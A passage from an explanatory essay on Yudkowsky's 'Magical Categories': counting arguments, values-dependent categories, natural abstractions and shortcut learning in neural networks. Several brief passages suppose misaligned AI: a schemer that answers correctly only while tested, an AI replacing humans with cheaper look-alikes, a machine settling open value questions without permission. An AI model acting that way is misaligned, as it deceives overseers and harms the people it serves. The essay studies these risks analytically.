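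In Belrose and Pope's example, there are 100 million problems in adding two numbers of up to four digits, and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to assign answers to problems has more than 430 million digits. Training on 992 problems leaves the answers to almost all the problems open. Of the assignments that fit the training data, the share that gets even half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Networks still learn to add, even though they can also represent the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do badly on held-out data. These "poisoned" networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53% on the test set, where chance was 50%, while ordinary training reached 98.5%.

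Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that you should give every possibility equal probability when you have no reason to favour any. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how you divide up the possibilities. A May 2026 post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, shows this with a classic puzzle about the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a point along a radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint. All three methods seem fair, and nobody can say which is right without knowing how the chord is drawn. The post argues that the same is true of an AI's goals.

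Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, raised the objection against *Magical Categories* in a comment many years after it was published. He argued that Yudkowsky was implicitly making a counting argument, and was too pessimistic about inductive biases because he followed an older style of theory that judges a learner by how many labellings it could fit. Gyges goes further and compares this reasoning to creationist calculations about proteins. A green-sensitive pigment in the eye would be extremely improbable if its parts had come together at random, but it is about 96% similar to the red-sensitive one, and evolution only had to get from one to the other.

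The most common reply to Belrose and Pope is that they should have counted settings of the numbers inside a network, which training adjusts, instead of functions. Many settings produce the same function, and a simple function corresponds to many more of them than a complicated one does because it leaves more of the numbers free to take any value. Several commenters on the essay argued that if you count settings, you should expect networks to generalise, though you might still expect them to end up with the wrong goals. This is a good defence of counting in principle, but nobody knows how to carry out the count for a real network, and one critic in the same discussion asked why the argument wouldn't also rule out image classifiers and speech synthesis, which work.

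Another reply is that testing would expose the failure in the parody but not scheming. A network that has memorised its sums will fail on new ones, so its designers find out, whereas a schemer would give the right answers for as long as it was under test, whatever its goal. This reply helps the case for scheming only if one already assumes an AI capable of scheming.

The objection defeats any argument that the machine will probably learn a wrong category because most of the categories that fit the examples are wrong. Yudkowsky made a weaker claim in 2008, that the learner's bias determines which category it learns and that this category could differ from the one the designers meant. Wilson, Belrose and Pope agree that the bias determines the choice, and nothing in Wilson's paper or Belrose and Pope's essay contradicts Yudkowsky's claim. But Turner is right that Yudkowsky's post treats a mismatch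 as the normal outcome without offering evidence about what real biases are like, which counting the categories that fit can't provide.

Belrose and Pope argue that deep learning must be strongly biased towards generalising the way humans want, or it would have no economic value. But engineers choose architectures, data and training methods by trying them out and discarding what fails. Muhlstein argues that the biases of today's learning systems come largely from this accumulated experience. If so, the biases should suit the kinds of cases researchers have tested the systems on, which for image classifiers include a great many photographs.

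### The aside about chess

Near the end of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky mocks in passing the idea of making a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves so that it can generate "winning" ones. He writes that people in the 1950s thought AI might be that simple and turned out to be wrong. Turner and others see the remark as the clearest sign that Yudkowsky underestimated what networks can learn from examples.

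AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the usual counterexample. It learned from games marked by who won, but it also started with the rules and searched through possible continuations in both training and play. It produced the games by playing against itself, so its examples improved as it did. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament in which AlphaZero's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, was 2470 with search during play and 1777 when its move-choosing network played alone.

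Chess programs can now play well without searching during a game. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, which appeared in April 2026, describes a network from the Leela Chess Zero project that reaches grandmaster level this way and beat a human player rated above 2100 by 5–0. However, the network was trained using AlphaZero's method, which includes search and self-play.

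The 2024 DeepMind network is closer to the aside, because it learned from a fixed set of examples and doesn't search when it plays. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks with up to 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million human games on Lichess. The largest reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans, but only 2299 against other programs. It can't have done this from memory, since nearly every new game soon reaches a position it has never seen. But the network learned from single positions rather than sequences, and its labels were estimated chances of winning rather than game results. Stockfish 16, a top chess engine that does search, made an estimate for every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken one processor about 24 years.

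Networks that learn from bare game records come even closer to what Yudkowsky described. In *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) trained the language model GPT-2 further on the text of chess games, and it produced plausible moves. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which reads a game as a list of moves, had a rating of 1755 against programs in the DeepMind tests. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) describe a 2024 result in which a network trained only to predict the moves in a set of human games played better than any of the people who played them. Even these systems learned to predict the next move, not to classify whole sequences as winning or losing. Nobody seems to have built exactly what Yudkowsky described, but he was too dismissive, since learning from examples goes much further in chess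 than he suggested.

Some of what a network learns from examples can carry over to unfamiliar cases better than the rest. Mészáros and colleagues trained a network of the same size on the DeepMind data, after removing all positions that are only possible once a pawn has been promoted, such as those with three white queens. On ordinary test positions, its moves were always legal, and 56% matched Stockfish's first choice. They then tested it on boards with up to 15 white knights and four rooks. Its moves were still legal 90% of the time, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice, and only 14% were among its top ten. White has a crushing advantage on such boards, so some of the other moves were probably good enough. Still, the network mostly kept to the rules on these unusual boards but lost much of its ability to choose good moves.

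The researchers could measure that failure because chess has a right answer on every board, including boards nobody has played. Checkmate means the same thing with 15 knights, and an engine can work out who is winning. No such engine exists for what a designer would accept as a smile, which may depend on values the designer has never had to spell out.

A preference for simple rules does not guarantee that a learner will find the intended concept. In the world with two attributes, the labels fit both "upturned mouth" and "human with an upturned mouth". A learner that prefers the shorter rule picks the first, which includes smiley-faces. A learner with a richer vocabulary might pick the second. If it had already seen millions of people and had a ready-made notion of a person smiling, the intended rule could be the shorter one, which is roughly what Shane Legg expected. Both learners would score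 100% on photographs of people, cats and boats, so the designers could tell from the test that the machine's bias suits photographs like those, but not which of the two rules it has learned.

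## Categories whose boundaries depend on values

A machine with a suitable inductive bias might learn the designers' rule for smiles. The third premise of the smiling-faces argument gives a reason to doubt this when the category is *unnatural*, meaning that its boundary depends on the designers' values. Yudkowsky introduced the term in an August 2008 blog post that works through four cases, beginning with one where values hardly matter.

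### From poison to paperclips

As Yudkowsky told Legg, an experiment can settle what counts as a poison. But most people would call a poison fatal if it destroyed most of the brain and left only enough for the body to go on breathing in a hospital, and merely dangerous if it destroyed one kidney. Yudkowsky argues that the facts alone don't determine where to draw that line. Both poisons destroy an organ, but we care far more about brains than about kidneys. The example is weaker than he suggests, because someone with no interest in human welfare would also want to separate the two poisons. A person with one kidney goes on talking and working, so almost any prediction about a poisoned person depends on which poison they took. Still, predicting what the breathing body will do doesn't settle whether it counts as dead.

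People faced roughly that question in the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage, whose husband and parents fought in court for years over whether to remove her feeding tube. A scan could show how much of her cortex had survived, but people had to agree on which facts mattered before it could help them decide whether removing the tube was murder. Yudkowsky points out that in earlier times she would have stopped breathing long before anyone had to decide. New technology had produced a case that people had never had to place on either side of the old boundary between living and dead.

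His last case is a person who wants a machine to fill the universe with paperclips. For most of us "paperclip" is an easy category, since we can check whether the thing holds paper together. But this person values paperclips for their own sake. They show the machine paperclips and near misses such as staples and glue sticks, and it sorts new objects correctly. Later it makes tiny molecular paperclips. Had the maker thought of these, Yudkowsky writes, they would have agonised for a while and then decided that these were not real paperclips. No experiment on a molecular paperclip can reveal that decision. (The machine could ask, which raises problems of its own.)

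An everyday category can become unnatural once it is somebody's goal. One commenter on the post explained that people can redraw the categories they use for description when the world changes, and small differences in how two people understand a word rarely matter. But someone who hands over a goal has to convey the category's whole boundary, including where it falls for kinds of objects that don't exist yet.

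### What the labels leave out

Part of the third premise is exact: no learner can recover from the labels alone a consideration that never affected any of them. Suppose Anna and Ben each label the same 1,000 photographs. Anna would reject a smile caused by a drug and Ben would accept it, but none of the photographs shows a drugged person, so their labels are identical. Write L for the labels, A for the hypothesis that the labeller has Anna's values, and B for the hypothesis that the labeller has Ben's. Then P(L | A) = P(L | B), and Bayes's rule for updating on evidence gives

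P(A | L) / P(B | L) = P(A) / P(B)

If the odds favoured Anna's values 3 to 1 before the learner saw any labels, they are still 3 to 1 after a million labels. A more intelligent learner can't do better with the same labels and the same starting odds.

But the starting odds can come from any source. A learner that has read thousands of arguments about drugs and consent might start with odds of 1,000 to 1 for Anna, and then it wouldn't need labelled examples involving drugs. The result holds for every learner, but it limits only what the labels contribute. Whether a machine will miss the designers' boundary depends on what else it has learned and on how much there is to learn about human values.

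In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines a programmer who tries to teach an AI what "worthwhile happiness" is. The AI first suggests a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some explanation and several labelled datasets, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a simulated world. The programmer explains that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship a good one. Each answer adds something that the AI couldn't have inferred from the earlier answers.

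The dialogue illustrates the claim but doesn't support it, and Yudkowsky introduces it as "a very bad example" that may still help intuition. He also contrasts values with facts. Human brains evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes, yet people discovered general relativity, because the same rules of evidence work everywhere. He thinks values have no comparable core, so a machine that does well on three moral problems may fail on a fourth.

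One of his reasons is that almost no 1,000-byte string has a shorter description, which makes a simple formula for human values unlikely. This is another counting argument with the weakness that Belrose and Pope identified, since human values are not a string picked at random. The long record of failed attempts to reduce human values to one thing, such as Jeremy Bentham's attempt with pleasure, is better evidence.

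Yudkowsky also says that writing a rule for worthwhile happiness would be at least as hard as writing a rule for recognising pictures of cats, which he considers impossible. Nobody has written the cat rule, but neural networks learn to recognise cats from examples, so a category can be learnable even if nobody can define it by hand.

### Shapelessness in moral philosophy

The philosopher John McDowell had made a related claim in 1981. He suggested that the acts people call cruel may have nothing in common that anyone could describe without already using the idea of cruelty. Someone who didn't share the outlook behind the word might read neutral descriptions of a thousand cruel acts and still be unable to say which new acts belong with them. Simon Blackburn named this idea *shapelessness*. It is compatible with the view that cruelty depends entirely on neutral facts, so that two acts can't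 differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way.

Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, notes that McDowell argued only that shapelessness is possible, and finds no direct argument for it in later work either. But Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks words like "cruel" can't be split into a neutral description and a verdict must accept shapelessness.

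Shapelessness would be a harder problem for a machine learner than any in Yudkowsky's argument. Yudkowsky treats the boundary of human values as a long specification that someone could in principle write down. If McDowell is right, there may be no such specification in neutral terms, and a learner that has only neutral descriptions could fail however many labels it gets.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith gave the standard objection to shapelessness in 2000. People have finite minds and learn a word like "cruel" from a limited number of examples, yet they can apply it to new cases. The best explanation, they argued, is that learners pick up a pattern the examples share, possibly a very complicated one. Tsu (2012) replies in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* that nobody has produced such a pattern, and that if it is too complicated to state, Jackson and his colleagues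 owe an explanation of how anyone learns it. This reply is less convincing than it was in 2012, because neural networks now learn to recognise cats from examples even though nobody can state the pattern they use.

McDowell's defenders could say instead that children have a lot in common with the people who teach them the word, including the capacity to be hurt. The children's success doesn't show that a learner with none of this in common would learn the word too.

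Väyrynen instead objects that evaluative words aren't the only shapeless ones. The things we call pains or beliefs may also have nothing in common that can be described in non-psychological terms. If so, a machine that learns to apply "belief" as people do has already learned one shapeless category, and "cruel" need not be any harder.

### Natural abstractions and the evidence for convergence

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, is much more optimistic about categories than Yudkowsky. According to his *natural abstraction hypothesis*, many different learners will arrive at the same categories because of how the world is structured. On this view, only some summaries of the world drop most of the detail and keep what is useful for prediction, so people and machines should tend to find the same ones. If "smiling person" is one of these natural abstractions, a broadly trained machine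 will already have it, as Legg expected.

The best-known evidence that networks converge comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). A network turns each input into a list of numbers, and inputs with similar lists are neighbours. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks had more neighbours in common with each other than the weak ones did. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model, and counted how many matched. The overlap was larger for better language models. They proposed that all these networks are moving towards one statistical model of reality, partly because few representations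 are good enough for many tasks.

The highest overlap was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement.

Two tests from 2026 had more modest results. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions to measure the scores that unrelated data would produce. They found that larger networks score higher on many measures by chance alone. After they corrected for this, most of the trend disappeared on measures that compare the whole layout of two networks. On one common measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85.

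Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that the agreement on neighbours is also coarse. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, both models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap for ten neighbours dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. Given a picture of a car, a vision model might now find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Agreement stayed steady when the researchers let the neighbourhood grow with the collection, so the networks share broad categories. Two vision models, or two language models, kept much more of their agreement on fine detail than mixed pairs did.

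Some stronger evidence for convergence comes from work, cited in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026), that translated one model's internal codes into another's without paired examples. Koepke and colleagues reply that such results come from restricted settings. Agreement also varies from case to case, and *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) reports that researchers can raise or lower it by choosing particular pictures.

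Almost all of this concerns things a camera can record. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, citing a reviewer who asked how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their mathematical argument requires each kind of data to contain all the information about the underlying events. A photograph of a smile doesn't show what caused it, so vision models could agree perfectly about smiles even if none of them could tell a drugged smile from a real one. Huh and colleagues also concede that networks may converge partly because researchers try to build systems that resemble people.

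Direct comparisons of language models with people have given mixed results. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models what came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". The correlation with people's answers never exceeded 0.37, compared with more than 0.9 between groups of people, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. When the models were asked for ratings on 14 scales, including morality, the best reached 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.89. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, a study of older models, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) traced much of the agreement on 40 German nouns to how concrete the words were. But *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that for 213 emotion words, larger models and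 models trained to follow instructions were closer to people.

These experiments measured which things a network treats as similar, not where it draws a category's boundary. Two learners can agree about similarity for every ordinary smile and still disagree about whether a molecular smiley face counts as a smile. There is fairly good evidence that learners converge on physical categories at a coarse level, but very little evidence either way about whether they converge on boundaries that depend on values.

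### Wentworth and Yudkowsky in 2024

Wentworth regards the natural abstraction hypothesis as his main disagreement with Yudkowsky. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he looks for the smallest change to his own beliefs that would lead him to Yudkowsky's conclusions, and finds that he would have to give up the hypothesis.

If the hypothesis fails badly, Wentworth argues, an AI can't faithfully represent what people mean by their words, so it couldn't reliably follow instructions. If it had a goal of keeping humans around, it would go by its own conception of a human, and would replace us with something that fits that conception but takes fewer resources. This is the smiling-faces argument applied to people instead of smiles. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in such a world. If the hypothesis is true, most human concepts have a reasonably short translation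 into the AI's terms, and the AI could follow instructions. He gives Yudkowsky about a 10–20% chance of being right.

Wentworth was working from a list Yudkowsky had published in 2022, in which he called the AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Yudkowsky's reply was milder, saying he wouldn't be surprised to find something like our concept of an electron inside an AI. He expected a worse match for concepts about action, and the worst for *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the workings of the mind that uses them. His example was the concept "easy to understand". An AI for which nothing takes effort might lack this concept and instead track how well each of seven kinds of method works on a problem. He considers human values heavily reflective, and thinks most people miss this because they mistake the boundary for a feature of the world.

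One commenter objected that a machine that predicts people also has to model how they work. Knowing the right answer to a maths problem, for example, helps you predict the mistakes students will make on it. Similarly, a machine would better predict what people say about their values if it had worked out what they are struggling to express. Wentworth returned to the discussion about a year and a half later and similarly suggested that "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural category for any mind that models humans, even one that never applies it to itself.

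This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's point about reflective concepts. Human minds are part of the world, so a boundary that depends on them is still a fact about the world. But this answer doesn't guarantee that the machine will model people accurately in situations they have never faced. Wentworth has put the probability that the things people care about are natural abstractions at 85% or more, but he is less confident that human values are.

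Yudkowsky suspected that more of the disagreement was about whether training can make an AI pursue a chosen concept, even if the AI has that concept. Wentworth replied that he didn't expect ordinary training to do this either.

### Cases where people have no settled answer

So far, both sides have assumed that there is a correct boundary for the machine to learn. But in the Schiavo case, people with the same medical facts gave opposite answers. A less dramatic example from the 2024 discussion is marriage. After a Catholic annulment and a civil divorce, a priest may say a couple were never married, and their neighbours may say they were. Another participant argued that even one person's values don't form a coherent system that extends to very unfamiliar circumstances.

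This complicates the paperclip case. Yudkowsky says that the maker would have agonised over the molecular paperclips and then rejected them. But such a difficult decision might have gone the other way if the maker had heard the arguments in a different order. If so, the intended concept had no boundary at that point. The machine would have settled an open question without permission, which could still be very bad, but it wouldn't have got an existing answer wrong.

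The designers might want a machine to avoid settling open questions. Yudkowsky's 2008 post mentions one such policy, treating beings that may or may not be people as people. Labels limited to "smile" and "not smile" can't express a policy like this.

The objection doesn't rescue Hibbard's 2001 design, because few people would hesitate to reject a galaxy of molecular smiley-faces, but it does narrow the third premise. Where people disagree as deeply as they did about Schiavo, there may be no intended boundary for the machine to miss. The premise is strongest where shared values would lead nearly everyone to the same verdict, as with the smile forced by drugs or surgery. But people have written a great deal about such cases, and a machine that has read this writing might be able to predict their verdicts without any labels.

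## Shortcut learning: using a cue that merely accompanies the intended one

A learner can get a category wrong even when the category doesn't depend on anyone's values, such as whether a tank is hiding among trees. *Magical Categories* illustrates this with a story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 200 photographs, half of tanks among trees and half of trees alone. They trained the network on 50 of each, and it classified the other 100 correctly. In the Pentagon's tests, however, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

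The researchers in the story had tested their network properly, but their test score applied only to photographs from the same source as their own, and the Pentagon's photographs came from a different one.

### Where the tank story came from

Yudkowsky warned that the story might not be true, since he had heard several versions and never found the original source. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, spent years looking for one and concluded in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that the events probably never happened. None of the versions he collected traces back to a firsthand report, and they differ on the decade, whose tanks they were and which photographs were sunny. In some versions the cue is the angle of the shadows, or the way a laboratory developed the film.

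The tank story probably began as a question from the audience at a conference. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky in 2013 that about fifty years earlier he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Fredkin didn't say that anyone had checked. Branwen thinks the talk was about work at the company Philco-Ford, where the researchers' image processing already removed differences in overall brightness. If so, Fredkin's guess was probably wrong. The army then classified the final reports, so the researchers couldn't publish results that might have corrected the rumour. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, spread the story widely in 1992.

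Something very similar did happen to Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whose account Branwen quotes. His students photographed insects of 54 kinds in vials of alcohol. They worked through one box at a time, and each box held a single kind. The pattern of bubbles in the alcohol changed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the parts of each picture it used showed that it was relying on the bubbles rather than the insects.

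### What makes a rule a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) defined this kind of failure in general terms. A *shortcut* is a rule that does well on a test set from the same source as the training pictures but fails on pictures that differ systematically from that set. The intended rule does well on both, while a rule that merely memorises the training pictures fails even on the test set.

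For example, researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training pictures was in the top right or bottom left corner, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. At least three cues distinguished the stars from the moons: shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use position, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing when the researchers put the shapes in other places.

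This is a small demonstration of the first two premises of the smiling-faces argument, and the researchers could identify which part of the network's inductive bias caused the wrong choice. Their network had separate connections for every position in the picture. A convolutional network, which applies the same detectors everywhere, could not have taken this shortcut. But nothing in the pictures was a reason to prefer shape, and Geirhos and colleagues say that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder".

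### Snow, scenery and skin

The best-known real example is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro and colleagues made it a bad classifier on purpose for *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), though people sometimes retell it as an accident. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

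The researchers wanted to know whether people would notice that the classifier was relying on snow. They showed ten of its answers, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a cue it might be using. The researchers then showed them which parts of each picture had led to the answer. After that, only three trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow.

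The same paper describes a less contrived case, in which a classifier learned to tell online discussion posts about atheism from those about Christianity. It classified 94.0% of the held-out posts correctly, but only 57.3% of web pages on the same two subjects. The posts contained headers and writers' names that revealed the subject, and the web pages did not. The researchers then removed many of these clues and retrained the classifier. Its score fell to 88.6% on the posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages, so choosing between the two versions by their scores on held-out posts would have favoured the one that did worse on web pages.

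In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how much unfamiliar surroundings affect a network's ability to identify wild animals. They used pictures from camera traps, which stay in one place and take a picture when an animal sets them off. They trained the network on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken at the same sites on other days and at nine new sites in the region. The network misclassified 19% of the animals at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones.

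When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones. Cropping removed about half of the errors, but the network was still more than twice as likely to be wrong at a new site. Lighting and scenery left inside the crop may explain part of this gap. Separately, a commercial image-recognition service gave the label "cow" 99% confidence for a picture of a cow in an Alpine pasture. For a picture of a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow". Researchers still use the camera-trap pictures as a test. For example, *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with pictures from the Serengeti to study recognition across regions.

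Sometimes the misleading cue is part of the object itself. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two things, they named the one with that shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, did so only 22.1% of the time.

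Surface texture is a good cue on ordinary photographs. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels put the right category in its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for the full ResNet-50. The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape 81% of the time.

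A network that calls a cat with elephant skin an elephant has learned a category that agrees with ours on nearly every ordinary photograph, because things shaped like elephants almost always have elephant skin. The human participants were told that there was no right answer, and in that sense the network hasn't misread the picture.

### X-rays that gave away their source

In 2020, several groups reported that their networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive cases from one collection and their negative cases from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a system the same way, using 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 X-rays from a single American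 hospital. The network did very well on held-out X-rays from the same collections, but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

The researchers edited the X-rays to find out what the network relied on. X-rays carry a small marker that distinguishes left from right, and its style differed between the two collections. Swapping the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray changed the network's estimate of the odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of an X-ray raised the estimate, because patients in the two collections had been positioned differently.

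DeGrave and colleagues also trained a network on better-matched data, with positive and negative X-rays from the same Spanish region, but it too did well on familiar sources and badly on unfamiliar ones. Even success at a new hospital doesn't prove that a network has learned to detect the disease, because some differences in how patients were positioned appeared in both the American and the Spanish data, and a network could use them in either place. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of COVID-19, although the models sometimes used the lungs.

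*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports a similar problem in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists assembled. Its positive and negative X-rays differed in sharpness and contrast. The same tests found no such difference in three collections that medical professionals assembled, so careful collection can remove at least some shortcuts. In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* still named shortcut learning as a major reason the first year of the pandemic had produced so few imaging models fit for clinical use.

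### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In the COVID-19 data, the shortcut improved the test score, so training for a high score favoured its use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied training procedures that can produce many models with equally good test scores. They call such procedures *underspecified*. The models may behave quite differently on other data, and a procedure that uses only the test score cannot choose between them.

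Researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The 50 networks scored almost the same on the ordinary test, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran *stress tests*, which check how a model behaves on specially chosen inputs. On heavily pixelated pictures, the networks averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A network's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on the pixelated pictures.

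They found something similar in ten networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in their random starting point, but their performance varied more on a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the networks had closely matching confidence levels on all four familiar camera types but not on the new one.

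These results strengthen the second premise. Engineers can hold the architecture, the data and the training method fixed and still not know which rule the network will learn, because its bias depends partly on chance. But the differences were modest. All 50 networks were bad at pixelated pictures, though some were worse than others, and the experiment doesn't show that changing the seed can make a network detect the weather instead of tanks.

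### Networks that had learned the intended feature too

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network that relies on a shortcut has often also learned what its designers meant.

Their main example was Waterbirds, a benchmark made by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way averaged 98.1% accuracy when test pictures had the same mix of backgrounds, but only 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

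Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A normally trained network scored 93.7% on the type of bird it classified less accurately, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. They also trained a network on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. It scored only 38.4% on its worst combination of bird and background, but 94% once the backgrounds were removed. It had learned to recognise the birds even though none of its training pictures had a misleading background.

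The explanation lies in how such a network reaches its answer. Most of its layers turn a picture into a list of numbers called *features*. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Suppose that z₁ describes the bird (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and z₂ describes the background (+1 for water, −1 for land). A positive score means "waterbird". If the weights are 1 and 2, a duck on grass scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. On a grey background, z₂ is 0, so the duck scores 1 and is classified correctly. The network gets the duck on grass wrong because it gives the background more weight than the bird, even though its bird feature is good.

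Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept all the features and retrained only the last layer, using a small set of pictures in which all four combinations were equally common. In the example, this might change the weights to 2 and 0.1, which would give the duck on grass a score of 1.9. In the real network, accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly better than a leading method that takes the combinations into account while training the whole network. Average accuracy fell by about four points, since the background had been a useful clue in most pictures. They repeated the experiment on three other benchmarks.

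| Task | Shortcut | Worst group, usual training | Worst group, new last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair or not | Whether the person is a man or a woman | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| How two sentences are related | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mentions of sex, race or religion | 55.6% | 70.1% |

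Unlike the network in the tank story, which learned the weather instead of tanks, these networks learned both the background and the birds. The learned concept was still wrong, but the networks already had the features needed for the intended one, and a few well-chosen examples were enough to make them use it. This supports Shane Legg's reply to Yudkowsky that a broadly trained machine would already have good concepts and engineers would only need to select the right one.

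The Waterbirds network already had broad training, from ImageNet, before it was trained on the benchmark. To test networks without this advantage, Kirichenko and colleagues made pictures with an easy half, showing a 0 or a 1, and a harder half. If the easy half always matched the label in training, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% on their worst group. When the harder half showed other digits or items of clothing, a new last layer could still identify them with high accuracy. When it showed cars and trucks, this worked well only if the easy half had not matched the label in at least 1% of the training pictures. A strong enough shortcut can therefore prevent a network from learning the intended feature properly.

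The repair was also much less effective at reducing reliance on texture. Training a new last layer raised the share of pictures that ResNet-50 classified by shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on repainted pictures raised it to 81.4%.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found another limit when they tried the method on photographs of skin. Nearly half of the benign cases in their data had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the cancers did. Retraining the last layer raised the network's accuracy on cancers from 64% to 86%, but lowered its accuracy on benign cases without a patch from 94% to 78%.

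Le and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture individual features responded to. Some features responded only to the spot and some only to the patch, but others responded to the spot unless the picture contained a patch, in which case they responded to the patch. Reweighting can't separate two cues that share a feature. Le and colleagues caution that such maps may be inaccurate and that skin photographs may not be typical.

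The repair also requires the right pictures. To separate birds from backgrounds, Kirichenko and colleagues needed pictures of waterbirds on land, and they had to know that the background was the problem. Some methods try to choose between cues with less help. The designers of a smile recogniser would need examples in which only the smile or only the unwanted cue appears, so they would first have to suspect the cue. The bird feature passed its tests on real birds, but those tests can't show whether it would also accept a wooden decoy, the closest equivalent in this example to a molecular smiley-face.

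### Whether scale removes shortcuts

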